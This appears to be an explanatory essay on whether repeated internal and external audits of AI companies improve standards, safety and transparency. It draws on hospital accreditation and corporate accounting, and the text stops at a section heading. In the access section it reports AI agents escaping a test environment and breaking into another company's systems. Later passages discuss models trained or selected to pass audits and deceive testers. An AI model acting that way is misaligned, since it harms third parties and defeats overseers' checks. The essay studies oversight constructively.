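# Internal and external audits of AI companies: whether repeated auditing improves standards, safety and transparency

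## What internal and external audits of an AI company are

An audit of an AI company is a systematic check of the company's claims and practices against evidence and stated criteria. In an internal audit, a team inside the company does the checking. The team is separate from the people who run the controls it examines, and it reports to the board of directors. In an external audit, an independent outside body does the checking, with access to non-public information. Both kinds of audit predate AI. Internal audit as a discipline dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

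Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, were late to adopt both kinds of audit. Their outside checks have mostly been tests of particular models, plus ordinary security certificates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily pledged to the White House that each would form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

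### Who could check a claim

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. The engineers who built the safeguard should already have tested this, and should know where the filter is weak and which prompts nearly got through. They also have colleagues waiting for the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

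A separate internal audit team would check the claim by asking for the test records, looking for failed runs missing from the summary, and checking whether the release followed the company's own rules. Its members might not prompt the model themselves. Their report goes to the board.

Outside evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception and scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's users do not share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that such bodies have mostly worked through an external interface, sending prompts and reading the responses. In the weapons case, a model may fail to help because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter blocks the answer, and a tester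 who gets only the filtered product cannot tell which. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test versions with the safeguards off, which some developers have allowed. Even then, a few weeks of prompting can at most support the statement that the testers found no evidence of the ability, which is weaker than the company's claim that the model cannot help.

An accredited auditor is a firm whose competence a recognised body has certified. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor, is one firm in this market, and its chief executive, Desai, wrote about the White House agreement in *Schellman CEO* (2026). But accreditation covers only the auditor, who would have few criteria for judging the company on the weapons claim. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. In September Krywko's *Can independent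 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still reported no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

A government institute could also test the model. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both examine models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems found in these tests. A government tester does not depend on the company's fees and may know things about weapons that a private firm does not. However, government testers have relied largely on companies' willingness to take part.

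### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often blur the distinctions between these activities. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen describes a team review of hundreds of assessment efforts in industry, academia and government. Some people used "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) as synonyms, while others used them for very different work. Bogen warns that a law requiring "an audit" could therefore result in a box-ticking exercise.

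Brundage and colleagues offer a clearer set of terms. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes third-party auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that already do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. Readers may want to discount the paper's support for auditing because of these ties, but they have little reason to discount its definitions.

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims and judges them against criteria. The criteria may come from the company's own policy, a law, or an audit standard, which is a written rule for what an audit must examine, how, and what its report must say. An audit may use evaluations and verification, which are both narrower. An evaluation measures something, such as how many questions about handling pathogens a model answers correctly. The measure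 is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Verification checks whether one specific statement is true, such as that the company ran its weapons tests on the version of the model it later released.

An audit produces assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a claim about safety or compliance is true. A benchmark score alone provides little assurance, because a model could score reassuringly low on pathogen questions while customers use a later version with web search enabled. Weak criteria reduce assurance as much as weak measurement does. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying its system, a claim that an auditor could fully verify while learning almost nothing.

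Much published work on "AI audits" would not meet these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems with several components, checked whether the audits had an independent auditor, followed a standard, and examined the whole system. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. About two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals.

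### The model, the systems around it and the people in charge

The weapons claim is about a model, but whether anyone gets help with a weapon depends on more than the model. Gomez and colleagues divide an auditor's work into levels. A model-level audit tests whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether its refusals hold up against people who try to defeat them. A system-level audit covers who can use unreleased versions, whether the logs capture suspicious requests, and whether anyone responds to an alert. It also covers how well the company guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters. A governance-level audit examines who decided to release the model, what they knew, and whether anybody could have stopped them.

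Findings about the model become outdated fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and are the most expensive to produce, because few people have the skills. Governance audits are cheaper, rely mainly on interviews and documents, and stay valid longer, but they can miss problems in the technology itself. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper but had left unpatched the known vulnerabilities that attackers used in its 2017 data breach.

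These costs make it tempting to audit the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to inspect instead of what carries the most risk. They use "abstraction error" for the broader mistake of applying a sound conclusion about one part of a company to the whole. For example, a flagship product might refuse every weapons question while a less restricted internal research version answers them. To avoid this mistake, they also want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware and how the company uses it, because gaps in those accounts could point to an undisclosed model.

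### Three layers inside the company

Internal audit is the third line in the Three Lines Model, a corporate governance scheme. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, published the current version as a *Statement of Position* on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it. The first line is the operating staff, who do the work and own its risks. The second is specialist risk staff, who monitor, advise and challenge the operating staff. Internal audit checks whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

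At an AI developer, the researchers who train the model and build the weapons filter would be the first line of defense. The second would be a risk team that sets the threshold for "too dangerous to release" and argues with the researchers about whether their tests are hard enough. Internal auditors would be the third, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) says their job is to "supervise the supervisors". They would examine both the filter's test records and how the risk team handled them.

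The third layer has power because internal auditors report to the board. If they answered to the head of research, that person could more easily suppress a bad report or cut the team's budget. The auditors may advise management but don't make management decisions, because they would then have to audit their own choices.

External auditors are outside all three lines, but internal auditors can assure them and regulators that controls are in place, as IIA UK's *The three lines of defence* points out. External assessors can also check a company's internal work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessors who verify or scrutinise the company's own risk assessment, so they need not start from scratch. Few AI developers were ready for this when *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* appeared. Most big technology companies had internal audit teams, though these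 often neglected AI's risks to society, and the paper urged AI research labs to set up their own.

### Access against independence

Auditor independence is freedom from financial, career or social ties that could bias the auditor's conclusions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by independence, starting with self-review and then a second team in the same reporting line. An outside organisation paid by the company ranks higher, and most third-party audits of algorithms work this way today. The highest level is a body that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. Internal audit is hard to place on this scale because its staff are on the company's payroll but answer to the board. Bogen counts it as moderately independent, but Brundage and colleagues consider it not independent enough to give credible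 assurance on its own.

Insiders tend to have more access than outsiders. Employees can open the training records and logs and ask a colleague what an odd entry means, but readers have good reason to doubt a company's account of itself. Outsiders can speak without fear for their jobs, but they often cannot see enough to know what to say. However, outside researchers and users come across behaviour in real use that controlled tests may not bring out, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees everything.

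How tight access can get became clear in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation consisted of three researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, which the parties had settled beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

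Charnock and colleagues propose to ease the trade-off with embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees and usually work in the company's offices. Critics think the evaluators would gain this access by giving up independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find the staff hard to criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also holds that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is a fair argument for embedding them.

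More access does not always help, either. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their internal access to a model, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to one layer was crucial for detecting a language model's lies, but access to further layers was not. None of these tasks resembles testing a model for weapons knowledge or searching a company's decision records, so the results don't show how much access those audits need. They suggest that an auditor who cannot get deeper access may sometimes do nearly as well with more data or computing power.

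### Standards, safety and transparency

Using both kinds of audit could combine the access of insiders with the freedom of outsiders. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluations. A dual auditing ecosystem is a more ambitious version of this, in which companies repeatedly undergo internal and external audits that use common criteria and can check or draw on each other's work. Proponents claim that repetition will produce shared methods, benchmarks and norms, and that AI will become safer and its makers more open as a result.

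Standards, safety and transparency can each improve without the others. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a fixed measure of bias. This makes companies' results comparable, which is progress in standards, but Bogen reports a long dispute over whether the measure reveals much and doubts about whether it changes anyone's conduct. Safety can improve without the public knowing, as when a government institute finds a flaw and the developer repairs it before release. Publishing a flaw does not guarantee that the developer will repair it, and Bogen has seen companies dismiss findings and carry on.

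Auditing could even become a substitute for openness. Brundage and colleagues, who use "transparency" to mean only full public disclosure, propose giving the complete audit report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. They have sound reasons for limiting access, since a detailed account of how a weapons filter fails would help people trying to get around it. But under these rules a company could undergo thorough audits every year and fix the problems they found, while the public learned little more than that it had passed.

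## How repeated audits are supposed to produce better standards and safer systems

No frontier developer has yet gone through enough rounds of internal and external audit for anyone to measure the results. The claim that repetition improves standards and safety therefore rests on mechanisms, most of them familiar from other industries. In theory, companies would behave better when they expect an audit, a second team would find faults that the first one missed, and auditors would carry good practice from client to client. Auditors' improvised methods would become templates and then written standards, which would be revised when an incident exposes a gap. Buyers, insurers and regulators would favour the companies that pass. Each step is possible but depends on a condition that is easy to leave out of the argument.

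### Preparing for a check

An audit can have an effect before the auditors arrive. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes how a laboratory that knows an audit is coming, and expects to lose money or reputation if it fails, has a reason to train and release models more carefully. For example, an engineer might rerun a badly documented weapons-related test of a model before anyone asks for the records. The audit would then have improved safety even if the auditors found nothing.

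Repeated audits make systems safer only if a company could fail them and would want to avoid failing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should report a safety failure even when the company repairs it before release. Otherwise a developer would have no reason to prepare for the audit, because it could submit an unsafe system, let the auditors find the problems, fix them and receive a clean report.

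Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how people behave during inspections. In the United States, inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, arrive unannounced. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission. Of those admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. The overall effect is small, and its confidence interval (0.01 to 0.22 points) nearly reaches zero. But when the researchers shuffled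 the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real dates gave a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffles.

Mortality rose again after the inspectors left. The improvement seemed unrelated to the things inspectors look at, such as hospital-acquired infections. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports the researchers' guess that staff were more alert while they were being observed. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if their staff were that alert all year, though this assumes that people can stay that alert for a year. The inspections therefore probably saved lives, but apparently not by getting hospitals to meet the standard.

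Preparing for an expected audit may bring lasting improvements. In *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, Devkaran, O’Farrell and colleagues followed a 650-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi through three rounds of accreditation over eight years. Each month they checked a random 10% of patient records against 27 measures of quality. Average compliance rose from 89.2% before the first accreditation to 95.2%, 96.3% and 97.4% after successive rounds. Most of the gain came as staff prepared for the first round. Compliance then fell slightly but stayed well above its starting level. The later rounds each added about one percentage point, perhaps because there was little room left to improve.

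That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one hospital with no comparison group, and one of the researchers worked in the hospital's quality institute. The measures also depend on what staff wrote in the records, and a hospital that expects inspectors may improve its paperwork without changing how it treats patients.

### Two teams and the faults that neither finds

The argument for having both internal and external audits is that every team has blind spots, and insiders may have different ones from outsiders. Apollo Research calls this defence in depth, and wants the methods to be as uncorrelated as possible. An internal team might read the incident log and see that nobody answered an alert, while outside testers might get past the weapons filter with a prompt no employee had thought of.

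For example, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares a tool sold by Snyk, which scans code for security flaws, with AI agents doing the same job. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, found all the flaws on the tool's list that let an attacker slip commands into a database, but none of those that let a malicious web page send requests in a user's name. The comparison favours Snyk because its own tool supplied the list and so scored 100% by definition. Even so, the agent's misses were concentrated in particular types of flaw, as one would expect if the two methods tend to miss different flaws.

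The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch is marked. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have used it since work by Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

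Suppose an AI company's internal audit finds 40 faults and an external audit finds 30, and 12 faults appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58. To estimate how many exist, treat the external team's 30 faults as a sample. The internal team had found 12 of them, or 40%. If it finds 40% of faults in general, then its own 40 faults are 40% of the total:

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

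On this estimate the teams have missed 42 faults.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, some faults are obvious to any team, such as a missing signature on a release form, and others are hard to find, such as a rare interaction between two safeguards. The obvious ones end up on both teams' lists and inflate the overlap. Because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

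Suppose six of the 12 shared faults were so obvious that any team would have found them. Without those six, the internal team has 34 findings, the external team has 24, and they share six. That gives an estimate of 34 × 24 / 6 = 136 less obvious faults, and adding back the six obvious ones makes 142. The estimate of missed faults is now 84, twice as many as before, although the teams' lists have not changed.

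The estimate can also be too high, for example when the internal team only reads records and the external team only tests models, because they will share few findings however thorough they are. Somebody must also decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same fault. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, so two audit teams can provide only a crude estimate.

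They provide even less if the external auditors read the internal report before they start. Doing so saves time and is part of what proponents of a dual auditing ecosystem intend, but it removes the independence that the estimate requires. External auditors could avoid this by investigating on their own before reading the internal report.

More testing of the same kind is a slow way to find the remaining failures. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, compares the problem to wildlife surveys, in which common species turn up first and rare ones need much more sampling. The paper starts from the premise that independent probes expose different failures, which is a reason to vary the method between rounds as well as between teams.

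### From improvised methods to written standards

An internal audit team normally sees only one company because, as Apollo Research points out, competition and antitrust concerns keep it from working on other developers' systems. An external auditor can work for several developers. If one client has a good way of logging failed tests, the auditor can recommend it to the next. The auditor can also notice when one client's safety culture is much worse than the others'.

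Repeated audits can spread lessons between companies only if the auditor has enough clients to compare and contracts that let it pass on what it learns. This is difficult in frontier AI, where there are only a handful of leading developers and they guard their methods closely. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but want the agreements to be public so that readers know what the auditors may be unable to say. They also object to developers quietly retraining a model each time a problem comes to light, which keeps other companies from learning what went wrong and what fixed it.

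Auditors in a new field have to improvise. If they reuse the methods that worked, those methods become templates, and results become easier to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests in which testers failed to make a model misbehave. They would have to state how many trials they ran, what they counted as a trial, the smallest failure rate they had set out to detect, and how strongly repeated responses to the same prompt resemble one another.

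That last item can greatly change a result. A tester who runs 100 prompts ten times each gets 1,000 responses. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. Without an agreed template, one company could report 1,000 trials and another 182 for the same amount of evidence.

A template becomes a standard when a body with some authority adopts it and auditors have to follow it. Repeated audits give such a body material to work with, but they do not create it. Someone must then keep the standard up to date. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year, ChatGPT acquired a new underlying model and the ability to read and generate images. They also mention AutoGPT, a 2023 program that used several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit of the model had tested for.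 They propose a permanent AI audit standards board to revise the methods as the technology changes.

Brundage and colleagues want new releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews, and audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. But people can revise a standard in response to an incident only if they hear about it and can find out what the auditors had checked, and they can do neither if the company keeps its near misses secret.

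One study of British medicine is a rare measurement of whether audit methods improve over successive rounds. Khan, Alderson and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, scored the reports of 23 national audits in 2015, then 20 repeat reports in 2017 and 14 in 2019. The share of reports that clearly linked recommendations to the audit standards rose from 26% in 2015 to 80% in 2017 and 93% in 2019. The share with specific action plans, stating who should do what and when, rose from 39% to 95% and then 100%.

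However, the organisation that commissions these audits published guidance on reporting after the first assessment, and Khan and colleagues make no claim about what caused the improvement. If the guidance caused it, repetition gave the auditors a chance to apply what a central body had told them. A serious weakness also remained, because none of the 2019 reports contained performance data less than six months old, and an AI company might have replaced its model in that time.

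### Rewards for passing

Preparing for an audit and fixing the problems it finds cost money and may delay a release. Apollo Research observed that auditors of frontier AI could make only non-binding recommendations, so companies could ignore them. It proposed giving regulators the power to enforce these recommendations.

Customers and insurers could apply pressure too. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. Governments would also require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance against AI risks, which would give insurers a financial reason to read the audits.

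These rewards help only if buyers and insurers can tell a demanding audit from an easy one. If every certificate earns the same contract or discount, companies will tend to buy the cheapest. Apollo Research predicts a race to the bottom if developers continue to choose their own auditors, who have a reason to please the client that pays them.

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four assurance levels to make differences between audits visible. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice in AI, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even an attentive insurer would have to take much on trust.

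### Repairs over many rounds

The example of the two audit teams covered one round. To see what repetition does, let n be the number of new faults that appear between one round and the next, as the company trains models, changes code and hires people. Let d be the share of existing faults that the auditors find, and r the share of those findings that the company fixes. If there are S faults just before an audit, the company removes d × r × S of them, and n new ones appear before the next round. The stock stops changing when removals equal arrivals, which gives

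S = n / (dr)

Take n = 50. In the earlier example, the internal team alone found 40 of an estimated 100 faults, so d = 0.4. The two teams together found 58, so d = 0.58. The stock of faults then settles at these levels:

| Share of findings fixed | Internal audit only (d = 0.4) | Internal and external audit (d = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (r = 0.9) | 139 faults | 96 faults |
| 20% (r = 0.2) | 625 faults | 431 faults |

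Adding the external audit cuts the number of faults by about 31%, whether the company fixes most findings or few. Fixing 90% of findings instead of 20% cuts it by 78%. A company that has one audit and fixes 90% of the findings ends up with 139 faults, while a company that has two audits and fixes 20% ends up with 431.

A company's systems can get steadily worse despite repeated audits. If the company with two audits and few repairs starts with 100 faults, it will have 138 at the next round and 172 at the one after. Its public statements might not reveal this. Once the number of faults at each company levels off, all four companies in the table fix 50 faults per round, because repairs must then equal new faults. If they publish only the number of faults they have fixed, they will look equally diligent.

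In the formula, preparation reduces n, a second team or a better method raises d, and pressure from buyers, insurers and regulators raises r. The formula is crude because it treats a missing signature and a stolen model as one fault each. It also assumes that auditors could find any fault with enough rounds. If each round adds ten faults that neither team can ever detect, 100 of them will have built up after ten rounds, however promptly the company repairs the rest.

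Medical trials also suggest that follow-up matters more than repetition. In "audit and feedback", someone measures health professionals' practice, compares it with a standard and gives them the results. Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* (2026 version, by Ivers and colleagues) covers 292 randomised trials. In the 177 trials with data comparing audit and feedback with a control group, desired practice rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The mean increase, weighted by study size, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). A quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement or got worse, and another quarter improved by 8.6 points or more.

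The gains tended to be larger when the feedback came with an action plan or compared people with top performers. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, they were smaller when people received feedback repeatedly. Khan and colleagues note that in the previous edition, effects were larger when feedback came more than once. Neither result is strong evidence about repetition, because both come from comparing different trials. Researchers may have repeated the feedback where habits were hardest to change. But a large benefit from repetition alone would probably have appeared more consistently.

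The growing number of trials has also taught researchers little about how to audit well. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* points out that three Cochrane reviews over ten years had all concluded that the effects are small but potentially important. It remained uncertain when audit and feedback helps most and how best to do it.

Research on hospital accreditation comes closer to the external audit of a whole company, and its results are mixed. *Consecutive cycles of accreditation and quality of in-hospital care* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2021) compared 12 Danish hospitals that complied well in two successive rounds with 14 that received only partial accreditation in both. Patients in the first group were not significantly more likely to receive the recommended care, although full accreditation in the second round alone was associated with better care. Because all these hospitals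 went through both rounds, the study can show whether a good result indicates good care, but not what would have happened without the audits.

Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) found in *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* that a tougher inspection regime in England did not reduce patients' falls or pressure ulcers. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, is more favourable. Of the studies it covers on clinical outcomes, 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. However, several of the favourable studies compare hospitals that complied well with hospitals that complied badly, and well-run hospitals may find it easier to comply.

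### Box-ticking, tuning and frozen standards

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known critic of auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with unintended harmful effects.

*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes how auditing changes an organisation from the inside. Auditors need records to follow, so the organisation builds reporting systems to produce them. Staff who keep producing these records come to treat them as the facts about their performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. For example, a risk team at an AI company might at first meet to debate seriously whether to release a model, and write minutes afterwards. After a few audits,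 the team might hold the meeting in order to produce minutes for the auditors.

Power's work also implies that auditing can spread and become uniform whether or not it works. Organisations adopt audits partly because audits make them look rational and well controlled, and staff then extend the practice beyond what the rules require. If every frontier developer ended up with similar audit reports, that would show that norms had converged, but it would be poor evidence that the models were safer.

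Power does not regard audits as inherently harmful, though. The 2019 paper accepts that an audit trail can make a value visible and practical when an organisation would otherwise neglect it. Safety may be such a value at an AI company. A researcher's concern is harder to overrule once it is recorded as an open finding, with a date and a person responsible for it.

Repeated audits create a separate problem when companies learn what the auditors will test. Apollo Research expects developers to train models to pass, directly or indirectly. Even without such training, if developers keep only the models that pass every test, those models may include the ones that are best at deceiving testers. Manheim and colleagues add that published test questions can leak into training data, so that a model is in effect trained on the test.

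They also warn against using audits as part of development, where a company patches a model and resubmits it until it passes. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model one time in five, and the developer makes only superficial changes that leave the model dangerous. If each attempt is independent, the chance that a dangerous version passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Auditors can keep some tests secret, but Apollo Research cautions against using even secret tests often, because developers would gradually select for models that pass them. This complicates the claim that repetition improves auditing. Reusing the same test lets auditors compare results from year to year, but each use makes the test less informative, as already happens with AI benchmarks.

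Manheim and colleagues argue that creating auditing standards is currently harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict one another and quickly go out of date. A numerical limit on risk can also become a target, since a company has a reason to stop just below it if reducing the risk further costs money.

The proposed standards board could correct outdated rules, but frequent revision would give companies less time to learn them, and a better audit result might reflect a change in the test. The proposal also calls for developers to take an active part in setting standards, while acknowledging that regulated companies have captured standard-setting in the pharmaceutical industry.

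Audits may also make a company less careful. Apollo Research lists this danger even though it set out to be an external auditor and so has an interest in the case for auditing. Developers might do less safety work of their own because they rely on auditors to catch problems, or use the auditors as a legal shield after an accident. In the earlier calculation, an external audit reduced the stock of faults from 139 to 96 at a company that fixed 90% of findings. If the company's engineers became less careful and let in 73 new faults per round instead of 50, the entire gain would disappear.

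### Questions for comparing audits

Auditing can lead to safer systems or to better paperwork, depending on how it is arranged. Readers can use six questions to compare arrangements as different as inspecting a nuclear plant and testing a language model.

1. Who chose and paid the auditor? A company that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one has less reason to prepare, and its certificate tells buyers less.
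2. What could the auditor see? Access limits the share of faults that an audit can find. If internal and external auditors see the same things, they are also likely to miss the same things.
3. Who wrote the standard, and who could change it? Companies that write their own criteria can leave out what they would fail, and a standard that nobody has the job of revising will fall behind.
4. Did the company fix the faults? The best evidence is a later check by someone else, because a count of repairs says little without a count of what remains.
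5. What did the public learn? Disclosure may range from a bare certificate to the full findings. It affects whether customers can reward good results and whether other companies can learn from bad ones.
6. Did harm fall? Compliance can rise while accidents continue, and accidents can become rarer for reasons that have nothing to do with audits, such as better equipment. The most useful evidence therefore compares audited organisations with similar ones that had no audit, or follows the same organisations before and after audits began.

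## Company accounts: internal auditors, outside auditors and inspectors of auditors

Company accounts have the most developed system of internal and external audits. At a large listed company in the United States, internal auditors examine the controls over the accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits both the accounts and the controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body, then inspects samples of the outside firm's work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after a run of frauds that outside auditors had missed or tolerated, about seventy years after audits became compulsory.

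### From voluntary audits to Sarbanes-Oxley

Companies first bought audits to reassure lenders and shareholders. The economist George Benston found that 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors in 1926. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress considered using government auditors. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress left auditing to private firms and made it compulsory for listed companies through the securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

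The accounting profession wrote its own audit standards, often in response to a scandal. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock because customary practice did not require it. The following year the accountants' professional institute told its members to attend stock counts and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them.

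From the late 1970s, the large accounting firms also reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest firms, came out in January 2002, a month after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt.

Enron, an energy trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million. Its outside auditor, Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so the same firm was doing both internal and outside audits, which are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen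 took him off Enron matters. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, the firm had collapsed.

Internal audit did better at WorldCom, a telephone company also audited by Andersen. Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team worked partly at night to avoid attention, and in June 2002 it found that WorldCom had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Cooper took the evidence to the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee audits.

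Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The law bars outside auditors from doing a client's internal audit and most kinds of consulting. Independent directors on the audit committee must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, a job that managers had often done. The PCAOB took over writing audit standards from the profession. It inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Fees on listed companies and brokerages provide nearly all its funding, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints its board.

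### One control, from design to opinion

Section 404 of the act connects the two audits. Managers must assess the company's internal controls over its accounts and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also test the controls and give its own opinion.

At a manufacturer, for example, sales staff might record January's shipments as December's sales to meet an annual target. To prevent this, an accounting manager prints a list of large sales from the last few days of each month and compares each one with the shipping records. If the goods have not left, the sale moves to the next month.

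Managers first write down the risk and ask whether the control would catch the problem if somebody carried it out properly. It might not if sales staff can keep a large order off the list by splitting it into small ones. Then somebody, often the internal audit team, repeats some of the comparisons to see whether the manager did them correctly.

The outside auditor follows a sale from the order to the ledger, questions the manager and tests a sample. It must also check that the list it samples from is complete, because even a careful review of an incomplete list proves little. Auditors often do this poorly. The faults described in the PCAOB's 2026 inspection report on Deloitte all concerned the auditing of revenue, and they included poor testing of data and reports.

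Suppose the manager makes several hundred comparisons a year, and the auditor repeats 25 of them and finds no mistakes. The chance of that result would be about 7% (0.9²⁵) if the manager had got 10% of the year's comparisons wrong, and about 60% (0.98²⁵) if the manager had got 2% wrong. The test is therefore likely to expose frequent mistakes but can easily miss a rare one, even if somebody made it deliberately to hide a large sale.

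When auditors find a fault in a company's controls, they judge how serious it is. A "material weakness" means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would not prevent or catch in time an error large enough to matter to investors. Even one requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the controls. The accounts can still pass if the auditor checks the affected figures, such as December sales, directly and finds them correct.

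The opinion on controls applies to the last day of the financial year. A company that discovers a weakness in August can therefore repair it, show that the repair works and receive a clean opinion in December. This gives managers a deadline and a reward for fixing faults. Manheim and colleagues oppose this arrangement for AI because someone who reads only the opinion will not learn that the control had failed for most of the year.

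Outside auditors can use some of the internal auditors' work instead of repeating it all. Under the PCAOB's standards, they first judge the internal auditors' competence, from their training, supervision and records. To judge objectivity, they then ask whether the internal auditors can go directly to the audit committee, whether the board has a say in hiring and firing their head, and whether any of them are checking a department where they recently worked. The riskier the control, the more testing the outside auditors must do themselves. They might accept much of the internal team's work on routine payroll calculations but very little on the December sales, where managers have a motive to cheat. They must retest some of the work they use, and they remain solely responsible for their audit opinion.

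These rules save money and limit the risk that the outside auditor misses the same problems as the internal team. Regulators disagree about how much internal auditors should contribute to the outside audit. American standards let them work on it under the outside auditor's direct supervision, while the UK has banned this since 2014.

### Whether inspecting the auditors improved audits

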